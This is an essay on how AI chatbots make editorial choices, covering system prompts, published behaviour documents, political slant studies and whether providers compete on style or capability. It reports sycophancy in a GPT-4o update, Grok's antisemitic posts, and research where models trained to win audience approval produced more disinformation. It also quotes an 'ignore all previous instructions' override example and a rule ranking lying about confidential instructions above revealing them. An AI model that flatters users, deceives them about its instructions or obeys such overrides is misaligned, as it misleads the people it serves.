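# Editorial governance as a point of competition between AI chatbots, and the disclosure of system prompts

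## What a system prompt is, and where a chatbot's editorial choices are made

The editorial governance of an AI chatbot covers who may decide what the chatbot says, favours or refuses, what procedure they follow, and how the company behind it records and discloses those decisions. An editorial choice is a decision about a chatbot's stance, sources, tone, refusals or advertising that could reasonably have gone another way. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot's provider is the company that offers it to the public (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for these four), and its owner is whoever controls that company. Comparisons between chatbots usually concern capability, meaning how well a model performs tasks on benchmarks or in real work. Editorial choices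 are harder to score, but they affect every answer a chatbot gives on a contested subject.

The best-known tool for making such choices is the system prompt, a set of text instructions that the provider, or a developer who builds on the provider's model, places before the user's messages. These instructions take priority over the user's messages, and users normally don't see them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives a simple example in which a system prompt forbids copyrighted content, a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach, and the model refuses. One product can have several system prompts, for example one each for its web app, social network account and developer interface.

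A provider can also steer answers in other places. Marc Faddoul (2026), in the Taipei Times, lists five layers of influence: training data, post-training, web search, system prompts and safety filters. Two more belong on the list: the provider's document on how its models should behave, and what the product remembers about the user.

### One question, seven layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their city should adopt rent control, a legal limit on what landlords may charge. People disagree about this partly over facts (how it affects the housing supply) and partly over values (how much protection current tenants deserve, and at whose expense). Seven layers shape the chatbot's answer, and they differ widely in how visible they are and how quickly they can be changed. The speeds given here are approximate.

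| Layer | Time needed for a change | Who can make it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, since it takes a new model | The provider | Very little, unless the dataset is open |
| Post-training | Weeks to months | The provider, with raters' and users' feedback as an input | Mostly the effects |
| Behaviour document | A text edit, though training may lag by months | Staff whom the provider authorises | All of it, if the provider publishes it |
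| System prompt | Minutes | The provider, and developers for their own products | Anything from nothing to the full text |
| Search and source selection | Hours to days | The provider and its search suppliers | The cited pages, but not the ranking behind them |
| Filters | Hours to days | The provider | At most, that an answer failed to appear |
| Memory of the user | One conversation | The user and the provider | Nothing, though users may see their own entries |

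The provider makes its first editorial choices long before a user asks a question, when it picks the text the model learns from. This determines how much of that text comes from tenants' campaigns, economics journals or landlords' newsletters. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training sets of open-source models, classified the texts by political leaning, and found that every set skewed left. The stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances in the models' output. In most cases the correlation was already present in the base model, the version that has only learned to predict text.

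Post-training turns such a model into an assistant with settled behaviour. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces bias to this stage, at least for geopolitical questions such as whose military action was justified, and finds that the language of the prompt can amplify it. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Political slant is a systematic tendency to favour one political side in content, framing, sourcing or refusals, and it may have different sources in domestic left-right disputes and in foreign conflicts. Rent control is a domestic dispute, so training data probably matters for it. But a correlation in open models is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, whose training data outsiders can't inspect in the same way.

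In post-training, human reviewers rate answers, though Faddoul notes that AI "teachers" working from written principles increasingly replace them. These ratings can change a model's editorial behaviour in ways nobody intended. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model using an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the model became sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. Asked about rent control, a sycophantic model would tend to agree with both a tenant who supports it and a landlord who opposes it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the episode as a gap between a provider's rules and its product, since OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy.

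Those rules sit in a behaviour document, a provider's published statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec and Anthropic's is a constitution; Microsoft published one in September 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked for different treatment of factual and moral questions. On the former the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, and on the latter it should generally give context without taking a stance. Rent control is both at once. Treat it as a question about housing supply and the answer should follow the evidence wherever it leads, even if that favours one side; treat it as a question about fairness and the answer should lay out the views and stop. The closest worked example in the document concerns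 higher taxes on the wealthy. The model answer has a paragraph of benefits, a paragraph of drawbacks and a closing sentence about balancing revenue, economic impact and societal values. Rent control would probably get the same treatment, unless the user asked for one side's case, which the model should then write. (OpenAI's example there is an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys.)

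OpenAI revised the Model Spec five times between September 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone on the company's staff can propose changes, that a broad group from different departments approves them, and that the text is usually zero to three months ahead of the models' behaviour. The October 2026 revision reorganised the document around five values because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. This seems sensible, but outsiders can predict less about a particular answer from a value than from a rule.

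The system prompt comes before the user's question in the model's input. Providers can change it immediately, without retraining the model, and they use it for patches. A summary on daily.dev lists the changes Anthropic made to its system prompt with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. One was a safeguard against people who press for a yes or no on a contested topic so they can post a screenshot, which would apply to a question about rent control. Anthropic also removed a note about the Trump presidency because the new model's training data already covered it. An instruction can therefore disappear from a system prompt while the behaviour stays, because it now comes from another layer, such as training.

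Faddoul is wrong to list Claude's system prompts among the secret ones, though Anthropic discloses them only in part. According to its *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is on. A user asking about a particular city's housing policy would want search on.

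When search is on, a retrieval system selects the pages the model receives. A local newspaper, a think tank and a tenants' union would supply different material on rent control, and the user sees only the sources the answer cites. Providers sometimes deliberately narrow the pool of sources. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI offered developers healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated medical index, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Faddoul adds that advertising in chatbot answers would raise further doubts about objectivity.

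Filters check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. They would rarely affect answers about rent control. They matter more when a state or a company wants to suppress a topic, and Faddoul gives the example of Chinese chatbots filtering references to the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Memory lets the model tailor its answer to the user. If the product has stored that the user owns four rental flats, the model may put the effects on landlords first, and it's arguable whether that is good service or flattery. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe an August 2026 change that lets Claude's users see, edit and delete what the product has stored about them. Topics such as beliefs and health are excluded unless the user switches them on. Memory is on by default for individual plans and off for Team and Enterprise organisations.

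A chatbot's behaviour can also depend on the user's subscription. According to Releasebot, on 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for signed-out users and those on its Free and Go plans, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Outsiders cannot always tell which layer a provider has changed. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI labelled a January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality as a system prompt update, but for several later changes of tone it described only the effect.

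### Whose instructions win

OpenAI publishes an order of priority for conflicting instructions, which it calls the chain of command. Root rules, which come only from the Model Spec, rank first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next are system instructions, which only OpenAI can give, then the instructions of developers (customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models), and then those of users. Guidelines rank last. They are weak defaults that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A system prompt, as people loosely use the term, can therefore belong to the system level or the developer level, depending on who wrote it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the October 2026 version of the Model Spec with its predecessor and finds this hierarchy fundamentally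 unchanged.

One of OpenAI's examples is a maths tutor. The developer instructs the model to give a ninth-grade student hints and never the full solution. The student tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the developer outranks the student.

The same ordering matters more on political questions. In another example from OpenAI, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the response OpenAI considers correct is to say no outright and give an argument. By the same logic, a landlords' association could build a housing adviser that always argues against rent control. OpenAI acknowledges that the user in its example may not know that the developer has replaced the neutral default. It promises not to use system messages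 to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, but it only encourages developers to follow the same principle.

OpenAI justifies this latitude by trusting that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". That is a bet on editorial competition, and it pays off only if users can notice the rules. Asking the chatbot about them is not a dependable method. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes when someone probes for confidential instructions, and placed revealing them below an outright lie. (The permission to lie covers only instructions explicitly marked as confidential.)

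### What system prompts contain

Neumann, Pi and Singh have made the most systematic study of what system prompts contain, using 1,309 prompts they assembled in July 2025. Only 32 came from official channels: nine from Anthropic, four from xAI, 17 templates from Microsoft's Azure platform and two from code used at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The rest came from popular collections on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with at least 5,000 stars (users' bookmarks). Of the GitHub prompts, 1,107 were for custom GPTs, single-purpose chatbots that ChatGPT users set up, such as a German teacher for beginners. The other 170 were for general-purpose products and tools, some of them open-source and some closed products from which people had extracted the prompt. Where they could, the researchers checked the open-source prompts against the products' code, which isn't possible for closed products.

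They first read 41 prompts line by line, the ones from Anthropic, xAI and Azure plus 11 open-source ones that they could verify, and sorted the instructions under 51 codes and then seven themes. Those themes seeded a software tool that uses language models to find recurring concepts in text. It produced 240 concepts from the full collection, which the researchers grouped into seven final topics:

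- role and identity: who the AI is, for example a writing tutor or a customer service agent
- capabilities and domain: what it can do and what specialist knowledge it has
- communication style and structure: tone, organisation, adapting to different users
- compliance, safety and security: harmful content, the law, protection of users
- deployment and operation: the date, the available tools, the technical setting
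- values and principles: objectivity, privacy, cultural considerations
- response quality: thoroughness, relevance, reliable information

All seven appeared in both general-purpose and single-purpose prompts, mostly at similar rates. Role and identity took up over 40% of the text segments in single-purpose prompts and over 25% in general-purpose ones. Deployment details were more common in general-purpose prompts, appearing in over 40% of them, compared with over 20% of single-purpose prompts.

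The first place to look for editorial choices is the values and principles category, which would include an instruction to be objective about rent control. Tone and response quality also matter, since what counts as "reliable information" on housing is part of the dispute. But we can't tell from the counts how much any instruction changes an answer. Neumann and colleagues point out that a two-word instruction such as "be harmless" may carry more intent than a page of formatting advice. The sample is also uneven, since about 85% of it is custom GPTs and only 13 prompts were released by Anthropic or xAI themselves.

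### Why every usable assistant involves such choices

A provider can't avoid editorial choices by deleting the system prompt, because the effects of post-training would remain. Skipping post-training as well would leave a text predictor that few people could use as an assistant and that, on Ceron and colleagues' evidence, would probably still reflect the leanings of its data. Greater capability doesn't remove the problem either. As OpenAI puts it, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". A very capable model might have access to every study of rent control, but its answer would still involve choices about what to put first and how much space to give the minority view.

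Refusing to discuss a polarising topic is also an editorial choice. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec describes such a refusal as a form of agenda because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Giving each side equal space is a choice too, and OpenAI rejected it in favour of giving views space in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them. On rent control, some people will think this approach is right and others will think it favours one side.

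Although every option is a choice, some can still be better than others, and publishing them is useful. When a provider publishes its rule, outsiders can test whether the answers follow it, whether it works the same way when the political sides swap places, and whether the provider is willing to defend it in public. OpenAI similarly argues that a public target helps people tell a bug from a feature. For example, OpenAI had already come out against sycophancy in writing, so critics could call GPT-4o's behaviour in April 2025 a defect by the company's own standard, and OpenAI couldn't plausibly present it as a matter of taste.

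A published rule may still be a bad one, or may describe the product poorly. According to Constantin, OpenAI conceded in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Still, outsiders can find and complain about a gap between a published rule and the product's behaviour, which is much harder when the rule is secret.

### How far the newspaper comparison goes

Faddoul describes the move from search engines and social networks to chatbots as a shift "from curator to editor". The older services decided which articles a person saw, whereas a chatbot writes the article. The comparison with a newspaper holds quite far on the production side. A newspaper has an owner, a house style, preferred sources and subjects it won't touch, and a behaviour document does some of the work of a style guide. Both sell to people who could go elsewhere. (Whether the law protects a provider's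 choices as it protects a newspaper's is a separate matter.)

The comparison with a newspaper mostly fails on the reader's side. A newspaper prints the same text for everybody, so a rival or an annoyed reader can point to what it published. A chatbot writes each answer on demand, for one person, in private, and two neighbours who ask about rent control on the same evening may get different emphases without ever finding out. No editor reads the answer before it goes out. The provider's staff set tendencies across millions of conversations but don't choose particular sentences. Unlike newspaper readers, users can also tell the chatbot to argue the other side, and it usually does.

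Newspaper readers tend to know roughly where their paper stands, but chatbot users have less information about the editorial choices behind the answers they get. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may mistake the effect of a system prompt for an inherent trait of the model. The prompt can also change between one question and the next, as when xAI edited Grok's several times within a week in July 2025.

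All this makes it more work to check a chatbot for slant than a newspaper, whose back issues a critic can read. The critic has to generate the evidence by asking the chatbot many questions many times, and often uses a grader model, an AI model that scores another model's answers, to get through the results. These tests still won't reproduce the memory, subscription plan and earlier conversation of the person who received the disputed answer.

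## Judging whether chatbots compete on editorial choices or on capability

People can prefer one chatbot's editorial character without checking it systematically, since tone and attitude show within a few messages. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly expects such preferences to shape the market. In *Differentiation and personality in AI models* (2026), he argues that once buyers can get much the same capability from several suppliers, the companies that profit will be those that "stake out a position nobody else holds". He thinks this may be the main competitive strategy in such a crowded field.

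O'Reilly uses the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's term "schismogenesis" to describe how groups grow different by reacting to each other. In his account, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began by trying to outdo one another's promises of safety, while Elon Musk built Grok to be different from the others. O'Reilly's model for differentiating a product well is Apple, whose 1984 television advertisement sold the Macintosh as a revolt against IBM without mentioning its processor speed.

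Capability may well be becoming a commodity, but it doesn't follow that chatbots will compete on editorial identity. Sellers of commodities usually end up competing on price or convenience. Editorial identity will decide which chatbot people choose only if they care about it more than whether a chatbot is free, is already installed or already has context on their work. O'Reilly himself gives a counterexample when he says that Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, "feel like siblings".

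### How far apart the leading models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it was released on 9 November 2026, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

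The research group Epoch AI, which compiles the index, finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over the old record equals a little over four months of progress. The lead lasted only about a week, because companies release models in jumps. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places both models at the top of the index.

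The four-month estimate is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than the figure Epoch used in November. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, and a three-point revision equals two and a half months at the trend rate. The rate also varies by company. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread that began in 2024 and still gets new posts) that Anthropic's line has been rising faster than OpenAI's since late 2025. At 20 points a year, for example, the same five points would equal three months.

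Epoch now also estimates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. By that estimate, a buyer who chose Astra over Opus 5.5 for overall capability had a 28% chance of choosing the weaker model. A second index, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), still ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

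Falling prices are better evidence of commoditisation than a close race at the top. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold a year. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol now matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also only six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

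Someone who asks whether their city should adopt rent control probably doesn't need a model close to the frontier. Any large provider's free chatbot can find and summarise the studies. If the chatbots' answers still differ in ways that matter to the user, much of the difference will come from editorial choices.

For coding and for agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision), however, capability still decides many purchases, and the ranking depends on the job. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record in maths but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven high-value fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, and found Fable 5.2 smart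 but expensive. A law firm and a software company could use those results to choose different models without considering tone or politics.

Nor has capability run out of room at the top. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees, including the two index leaders. When no product can fully do the job, buyers have good reason to pay for the one that comes closest. At the other end, Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. O'Reilly's claim is therefore most plausible for everyday questions and least plausible for demanding professional work, which is where OpenAI aims its newest model. (In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company pitches Astra at customers' "hardest projects" and Sol at everyday work.)

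### What the economics of newspapers predicts

Economists have studied a similar market, newspapers, where the editorial choice is slant. In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assume that readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed but also dislike slant in itself. If all readers share a belief, every paper slants towards it, and competition lowers prices without removing the slant. If readers disagree, a monopolist who wants to sell to everyone stays in the middle, but two rivals move apart, to positions more extreme than those of their most extreme readers, because similar papers have to undercut each other's prices.

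That last mechanism is weak for consumer chatbots, because most people don't pay. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) cites a Financial Times figure of around 5% of ChatGPT users on paid plans. Without prices to keep high, two equally good providers each have a reason to move towards the middle, because the one nearer the centre attracts more users. Of the two reasons for slant, only readers' taste for confirmation applies fully to consumer chatbots.

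Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro explain slant differently in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers want the truth but can't directly observe a source's quality, so they judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. This gives a newspaper that wants to look competent a reason to shade its reports towards its readers' expectations. Slant shrinks when readers soon learn what really happened, and competition can help by giving them a second source to check against. For chatbots, this implies that providers will compete on accuracy in coding, where users can test the program, and will be more tempted to tell users what they expect to hear about rent control, where they get no such feedback.

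*What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), by the same two economists, tested the role of owners. It scored American daily newspapers by how closely their language resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity explained far less. This finding applies poorly to chatbots. The economists could compare newspapers that one chain owned in towns with different politics, but a chatbot provider sells much the same product everywhere. xAI has also changed Grok's answers in directions its owner publicly asked for.

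A simple example combines slant with capability. Users are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 according to the editorial character they prefer. Provider A is at 0.3, provider B is at 0.7, and both are free. Each user loses 10 points of satisfaction per unit of distance from the provider they choose. If the products are equally capable, users below 0.5 choose A and those above it choose B.

If A has a quality lead of 2 points, the user at position x is indifferent when 10(x − 0.3) − 2 = 10(0.7 − x), which gives x = 0.6, so A gets 60% of users. In general, A's share is 0.5 plus the lead divided by 20, as long as the lead is below 4. Once the lead exceeds 4, A's share jumps from 70% to 100%. Everyone to the right of 0.7 is exactly 0.4 further from A than from B, which lowers A's appeal to them by 4 points relative to B, so any larger lead makes them all prefer A.

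The jump comes from assuming that dissatisfaction rises linearly with distance. If it rises with the square of the distance instead, the share increases smoothly but still reaches 100% at a lead of 4.

| A's quality lead | A's share if the cost is 10 × distance | A's share if the cost is 10 × distance squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 65% | 87.5% |
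| Above 4 | 100% | 100% |

If A copies B's position while keeping its lead of 2, every user prefers A, so the stronger company gains from similarity. B can keep users only if its position is more than 0.2 away from A's. This suggests that strongly distinctive identities will tend to come from providers that are behind or enter the market late, which fits the conservative chatbots discussed below fairly well.

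Personalisation also changes the result. If users can adjust a chatbot's tone and emphasis through instructions or memory, and this reduces the taste cost from 10 to 3, a lead of only 1.2 is enough to win every user. The better chatbots adapt to each user, the less differences in default editorial character protect a weaker rival, and the more capability determines which chatbot people choose.

### Partisan chatbots and partisan users

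Explicitly political chatbots are a natural place to look for evidence that editorial identity sells products on its own. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at the American think tank Brookings tested 2025 versions of seven chatbots. Two were explicitly political, Arya from the conservative social network Gab and Truth Search from Donald Trump's Truth Social. The other five were the mainstream chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok.

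The researchers gave each chatbot the 62-question Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social scale, and the Pew Research Center's 16-question typology quiz. They asked each question three times, each in a fresh chat, and entered the most frequent answer. When a chatbot declined to answer, they told it up to five times to pick one of the options.

ChatGPT, Claude and Llama leaned left when they answered, much as they had in earlier tests. Gemini consistently refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". The visible editorial differences among four of the five mainstream products were therefore much more in how readily they answered than in their political positions.

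Arya did differ from the other models. It was the most conservative on both scales of the Political Compass and fell at the right-hand end of Pew's scale. Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the others gave both 50 or declined. It was also unreliable. Its answers changed between repetitions on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes scrambled the words "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong". In terms of the worked example, Gab held a position far from its competitors' and was well behind them on quality.

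Truth Search runs on Perplexity, an AI search service, and Truth Social seems to have customised little apart from the sources. The chatbot cited a handful of conservative outlets for every question, often linking to articles that had little to do with it, and still scored left of centre on both tests. An owner can evidently give a chatbot a political label and restrict what it cites, yet still get much the same answers as other chatbots give.

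Forced-choice quizzes are a crude measure, as Brookings acknowledges, and people rarely ask a chatbot about rent control by offering it four levels of agreement. A bigger limitation for judging competition is that the quizzes measure only what companies supply. They can show that Gab is able to build a right-wing chatbot, but not how many people choose one because of its politics.

YouGov survey data measure demand more directly, because they record which chatbots each party's supporters prefer. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times used them in an analysis summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with simulated users. Half of the simulated users had no political background, and half had a persona based on real Americans' answers. He used the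 YouGov data to determine which chatbot each simulated user talked to.

Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. All of them moved people with extreme views closer to the middle, even when the chatbot had information about the user's leanings. If partisans were choosing chatbots to hear their beliefs confirmed, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, those with extreme views were not getting what they wanted.

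The simulated users couldn't get annoyed and leave, which is the behaviour that matters most here. Party differences in use also don't show what causes them. A Republican may use Grok because of its answers, because of Musk, or because it was already available in X, Musk's social network, and a Democrat may avoid it for any of the same reasons.

### What blind votes reveal about taste

Caoui has the most useful evidence on the trade-off between capability and style. The data come from LMArena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two randomly chosen anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The full dataset contains 241,768 contests from mid-2024 and mid-2025. Caoui's statistical model uses the English ones to estimate how much each feature of an answer or an AI model adds to its chance of winning, and lets tastes vary by user and by prompt.

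Nearly all users valued capability, though how much depended on the task. Their preferences on formatting, readability and tone varied more from person to person, which is roughly what you'd expect if style were to separate products as O'Reilly describes. The companies' styles were also already diverging, as OpenAI's models became easier to read over time while Anthropic's came to use more complex words and less gushing language.

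The coefficients allow a rough comparison of tone and capability. Ten extra points on a 100-point benchmark index raised a response's estimated value by 0.341, while a tentative tone lowered it by 0.215, about as much as losing six index points. (Epoch's index uses a different scale.) The tone penalty is awkward for providers that want careful answers on contested subjects such as rent control, since hedging is the easiest way to sound fair and users seem to value hedged answers less.

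Caoui then estimated that users became 38% better off between July 2024 and July 2025 if they pick the best model for each prompt, and 54% better off if they stick with one provider. In the first case, gains in model intelligence accounted for 61% of the improvement for the average user and 71% for coding. Tone, readability and formatting made up most of the rest, and their share reached 44% for practical guidance.

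The 61% describes improvement over a year, not capability's share of why people choose one chatbot over another. Every major provider improved, and a rise in capability that they all share makes users better off without setting the products apart. The figure is therefore compatible with either view of competition.

The data also leave out most of the editorial choices at issue. They cover the tone and formatting of answers, but not a chatbot's position on rent control or its choice of sources. Voters didn't know which company's chatbot had written each answer, so the votes don't capture a refusal to use Grok because of Musk or a preference for Claude because of Anthropic's reputation. The comparisons also left out prices and the difficulty of switching chatbots. LMArena's voters are more technical than the public, and their conversations averaged 1.3 turns, which is too short for people to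 grow fond of a chatbot's personality or tire of it.

### Measured reactions to a company's decisions

The best evidence would come from users joining or leaving after a provider changed an editorial policy while the model's capability stayed the same. In 2025 and 2026, companies made many decisions that could provide such evidence, on advertising, military contracts, tone and adult content.

One of the clearest cases of competition on editorial choices involves tone. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought the older model back. Caoui attributes this reversal to users' sustained preference for GPT-4o's style over a more intelligent successor. GPT-4o had also become sycophantic after an update that April, so what users defended may have included some of what critics complained about.

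The episode is stronger evidence that style matters than that it separates companies. OpenAI solved the problem by offering both models. A provider that offers several personalities doesn't need to pick a single position, and a user who dislikes one of them can switch to another without leaving the company.

O'Reilly's essay offers evidence pointing the other way. He writes that many users adopted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when Claude Fable became temporarily unavailable. He had also switched to Sol mid-project after using up his Fable allowance, and it continued Claude's work from the same point. Loyalty to a company's values doesn't seem to have kept these users from switching for long once they couldn't use its product. But the evidence is anecdotal, with no user numbers, and it concerns work tasks, where editorial character matters least.

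Public outrage is a poor substitute for data on whether users leave. After Grok's antisemitic "MechaHitler" posts in July 2025, members of Congress from both parties sent a letter and the Anti-Defamation League issued a rebuke. These reactions show that an editorial failure can damage a provider's reputation, but not that Grok lost users. Similarly, when people boycott a chatbot over advertising or a military contract, a jump in app deletions that week mostly reflects attention to the news. It is stronger evidence if the people who left are still gone three months later. It would also help to know which chatbot they moved to and whether that rival had released a better model the same month, which is often the case at the current pace of releases.

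### Other reasons people stay with a chatbot

Even a lasting difference between two companies' user bases may have little to do with editorial choices.

Default placement is probably the largest of the alternatives. Google can put Gemini into its search engine and Gmail, where people encounter it without choosing a chatbot. Caoui notes that the LMArena data can't capture this. If Gemini gains users because a button appeared above their inbox, its editorial policy has little to do with the gain.

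Price matters more to developers and companies than to consumers, most of whom use free versions. OpenAI charges developers $8 per million tokens (chunks of text) of input and $40 per million of output for GPT-6.2 Astra, against $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis. But price and benchmark performance don't fully explain which models buyers choose. Caoui cites work by Nagle and Yue on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, where closed models dominated usage even when open ones were cheaper and performed better. Trust in a provider's conduct could explain this, but so could habit or reliability.

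Memory and accumulated context tie people to a provider more gradually. O'Reilly describes how his prompts and Claude's memory of his work have adapted to each other. He tried to package one routine as a "skill", a reusable set of instructions that colleagues could run, but it worked worse without his context. He also still does many tasks on his personal account because he hasn't worked out how to move the context to his company one. Presumably both accounts offer the same Claude with the same values, so editorial identity can't explain why he keeps using the personal one.

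O'Reilly treats this lock-in as part of what makes someone a "Claude user", but it's better to separate it from a preference for Claude's editorial character. A common format for exporting memory, which O'Reilly asks for, would help people who stay because they can't take their history with them, whereas people who stay for the editorial character already have the product they want.

Business customers, by contrast, probably give the providers that depend on them a reason to keep the default bland. A bank that puts an assistant in front of its customers has little to gain from a chatbot with opinions, and can set the tone with its own system prompt. It also chooses on behalf of thousands of people, and most firms send the vast majority of their use to a single model, according to research by Demirer and colleagues that Caoui cites. Providers that sell to the American government also have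 a reason to keep the default bland, because since 2025 it has asked for "ideological neutrality" in the models it buys. A provider can use neutrality as a market position too, but all its competitors can claim it at the same time, so it does little to distinguish them.

### Whether competition produces accuracy or flattery

A rival prediction to O'Reilly's is that competition will make chatbots more accurate and more alike. Burn-Murdoch makes a version of this case in the analysis Hvylya reports. He argues that social networks profit from sensational material, whereas AI companies compete to sell accurate and objective tools and face liability for harmful content. Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model also supports this prediction, because a user can put the same question to a second chatbot in seconds. The worked example does too, because the stronger provider gains by copying the weaker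 one's editorial position.

The mainstream chatbots look alike in the Brookings results, but that doesn't mean they are accurate. Four chatbots with the same lean may have inherited it from overlapping training data, and competition won't correct it if they also please the same broad group of users. This is Mullainathan and Shleifer's case of shared beliefs, and the slant it predicts would not show up in a comparison of the leading products.

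Competition for approval can also make models behave more harmfully. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model, playing 20 different people, picked the ones it preferred, and the researchers trained the two models on those. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour they checked. For instance, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% under one training method.

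The result is real but less dramatic than the abstract suggests. Under the same training method, the share of disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. For elections, the abstract lists Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes alongside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, although the two figures come from different models. The models were also writing advertisements and propaganda, which is very different from answering a question about housing policy. Still, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up clicks in April 2025 applied the same principle to a real product and produced flattery.

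These findings are consistent if the effect of competition depends on what companies compete for. Competition rewards accuracy when users can tell whether an answer is right, but it rewards pleasing answers when users can only tell whether they liked them. A regulator who wants to know whether more competition will help should therefore ask which signals a provider uses to train and select its models. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, argue that European law largely overlooks how the market itself shapes what chatbots say, because the AI Act sets duties for those who build and deploy models and the Digital Services Act governs content on platforms. They want competition policy to fill this gap. That seems reasonable, although adding competitors that seek the same user approval may not improve chatbots' answers.

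On present evidence, capability, price and placement probably explain more of who uses which chatbot than editorial choices do. Style seems to matter a good deal for everyday conversation and advice. There is little evidence that political slant moves many users, but Arya is a bad test of demand for it because the chatbot's quality is poor, and a competent one with the same politics might do much better.

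### Market data that would decide the matter

Providers already hold much of the data needed to settle this question. In October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6's tone but did not apply this change to the main model on the Plus and Pro plans, which created something close to a natural experiment. Comparing how much paying and free users use the chatbot would prove little because the two groups differ, but comparing how each group's use changed after that date would show whether tone alone drives people away or brings them back.

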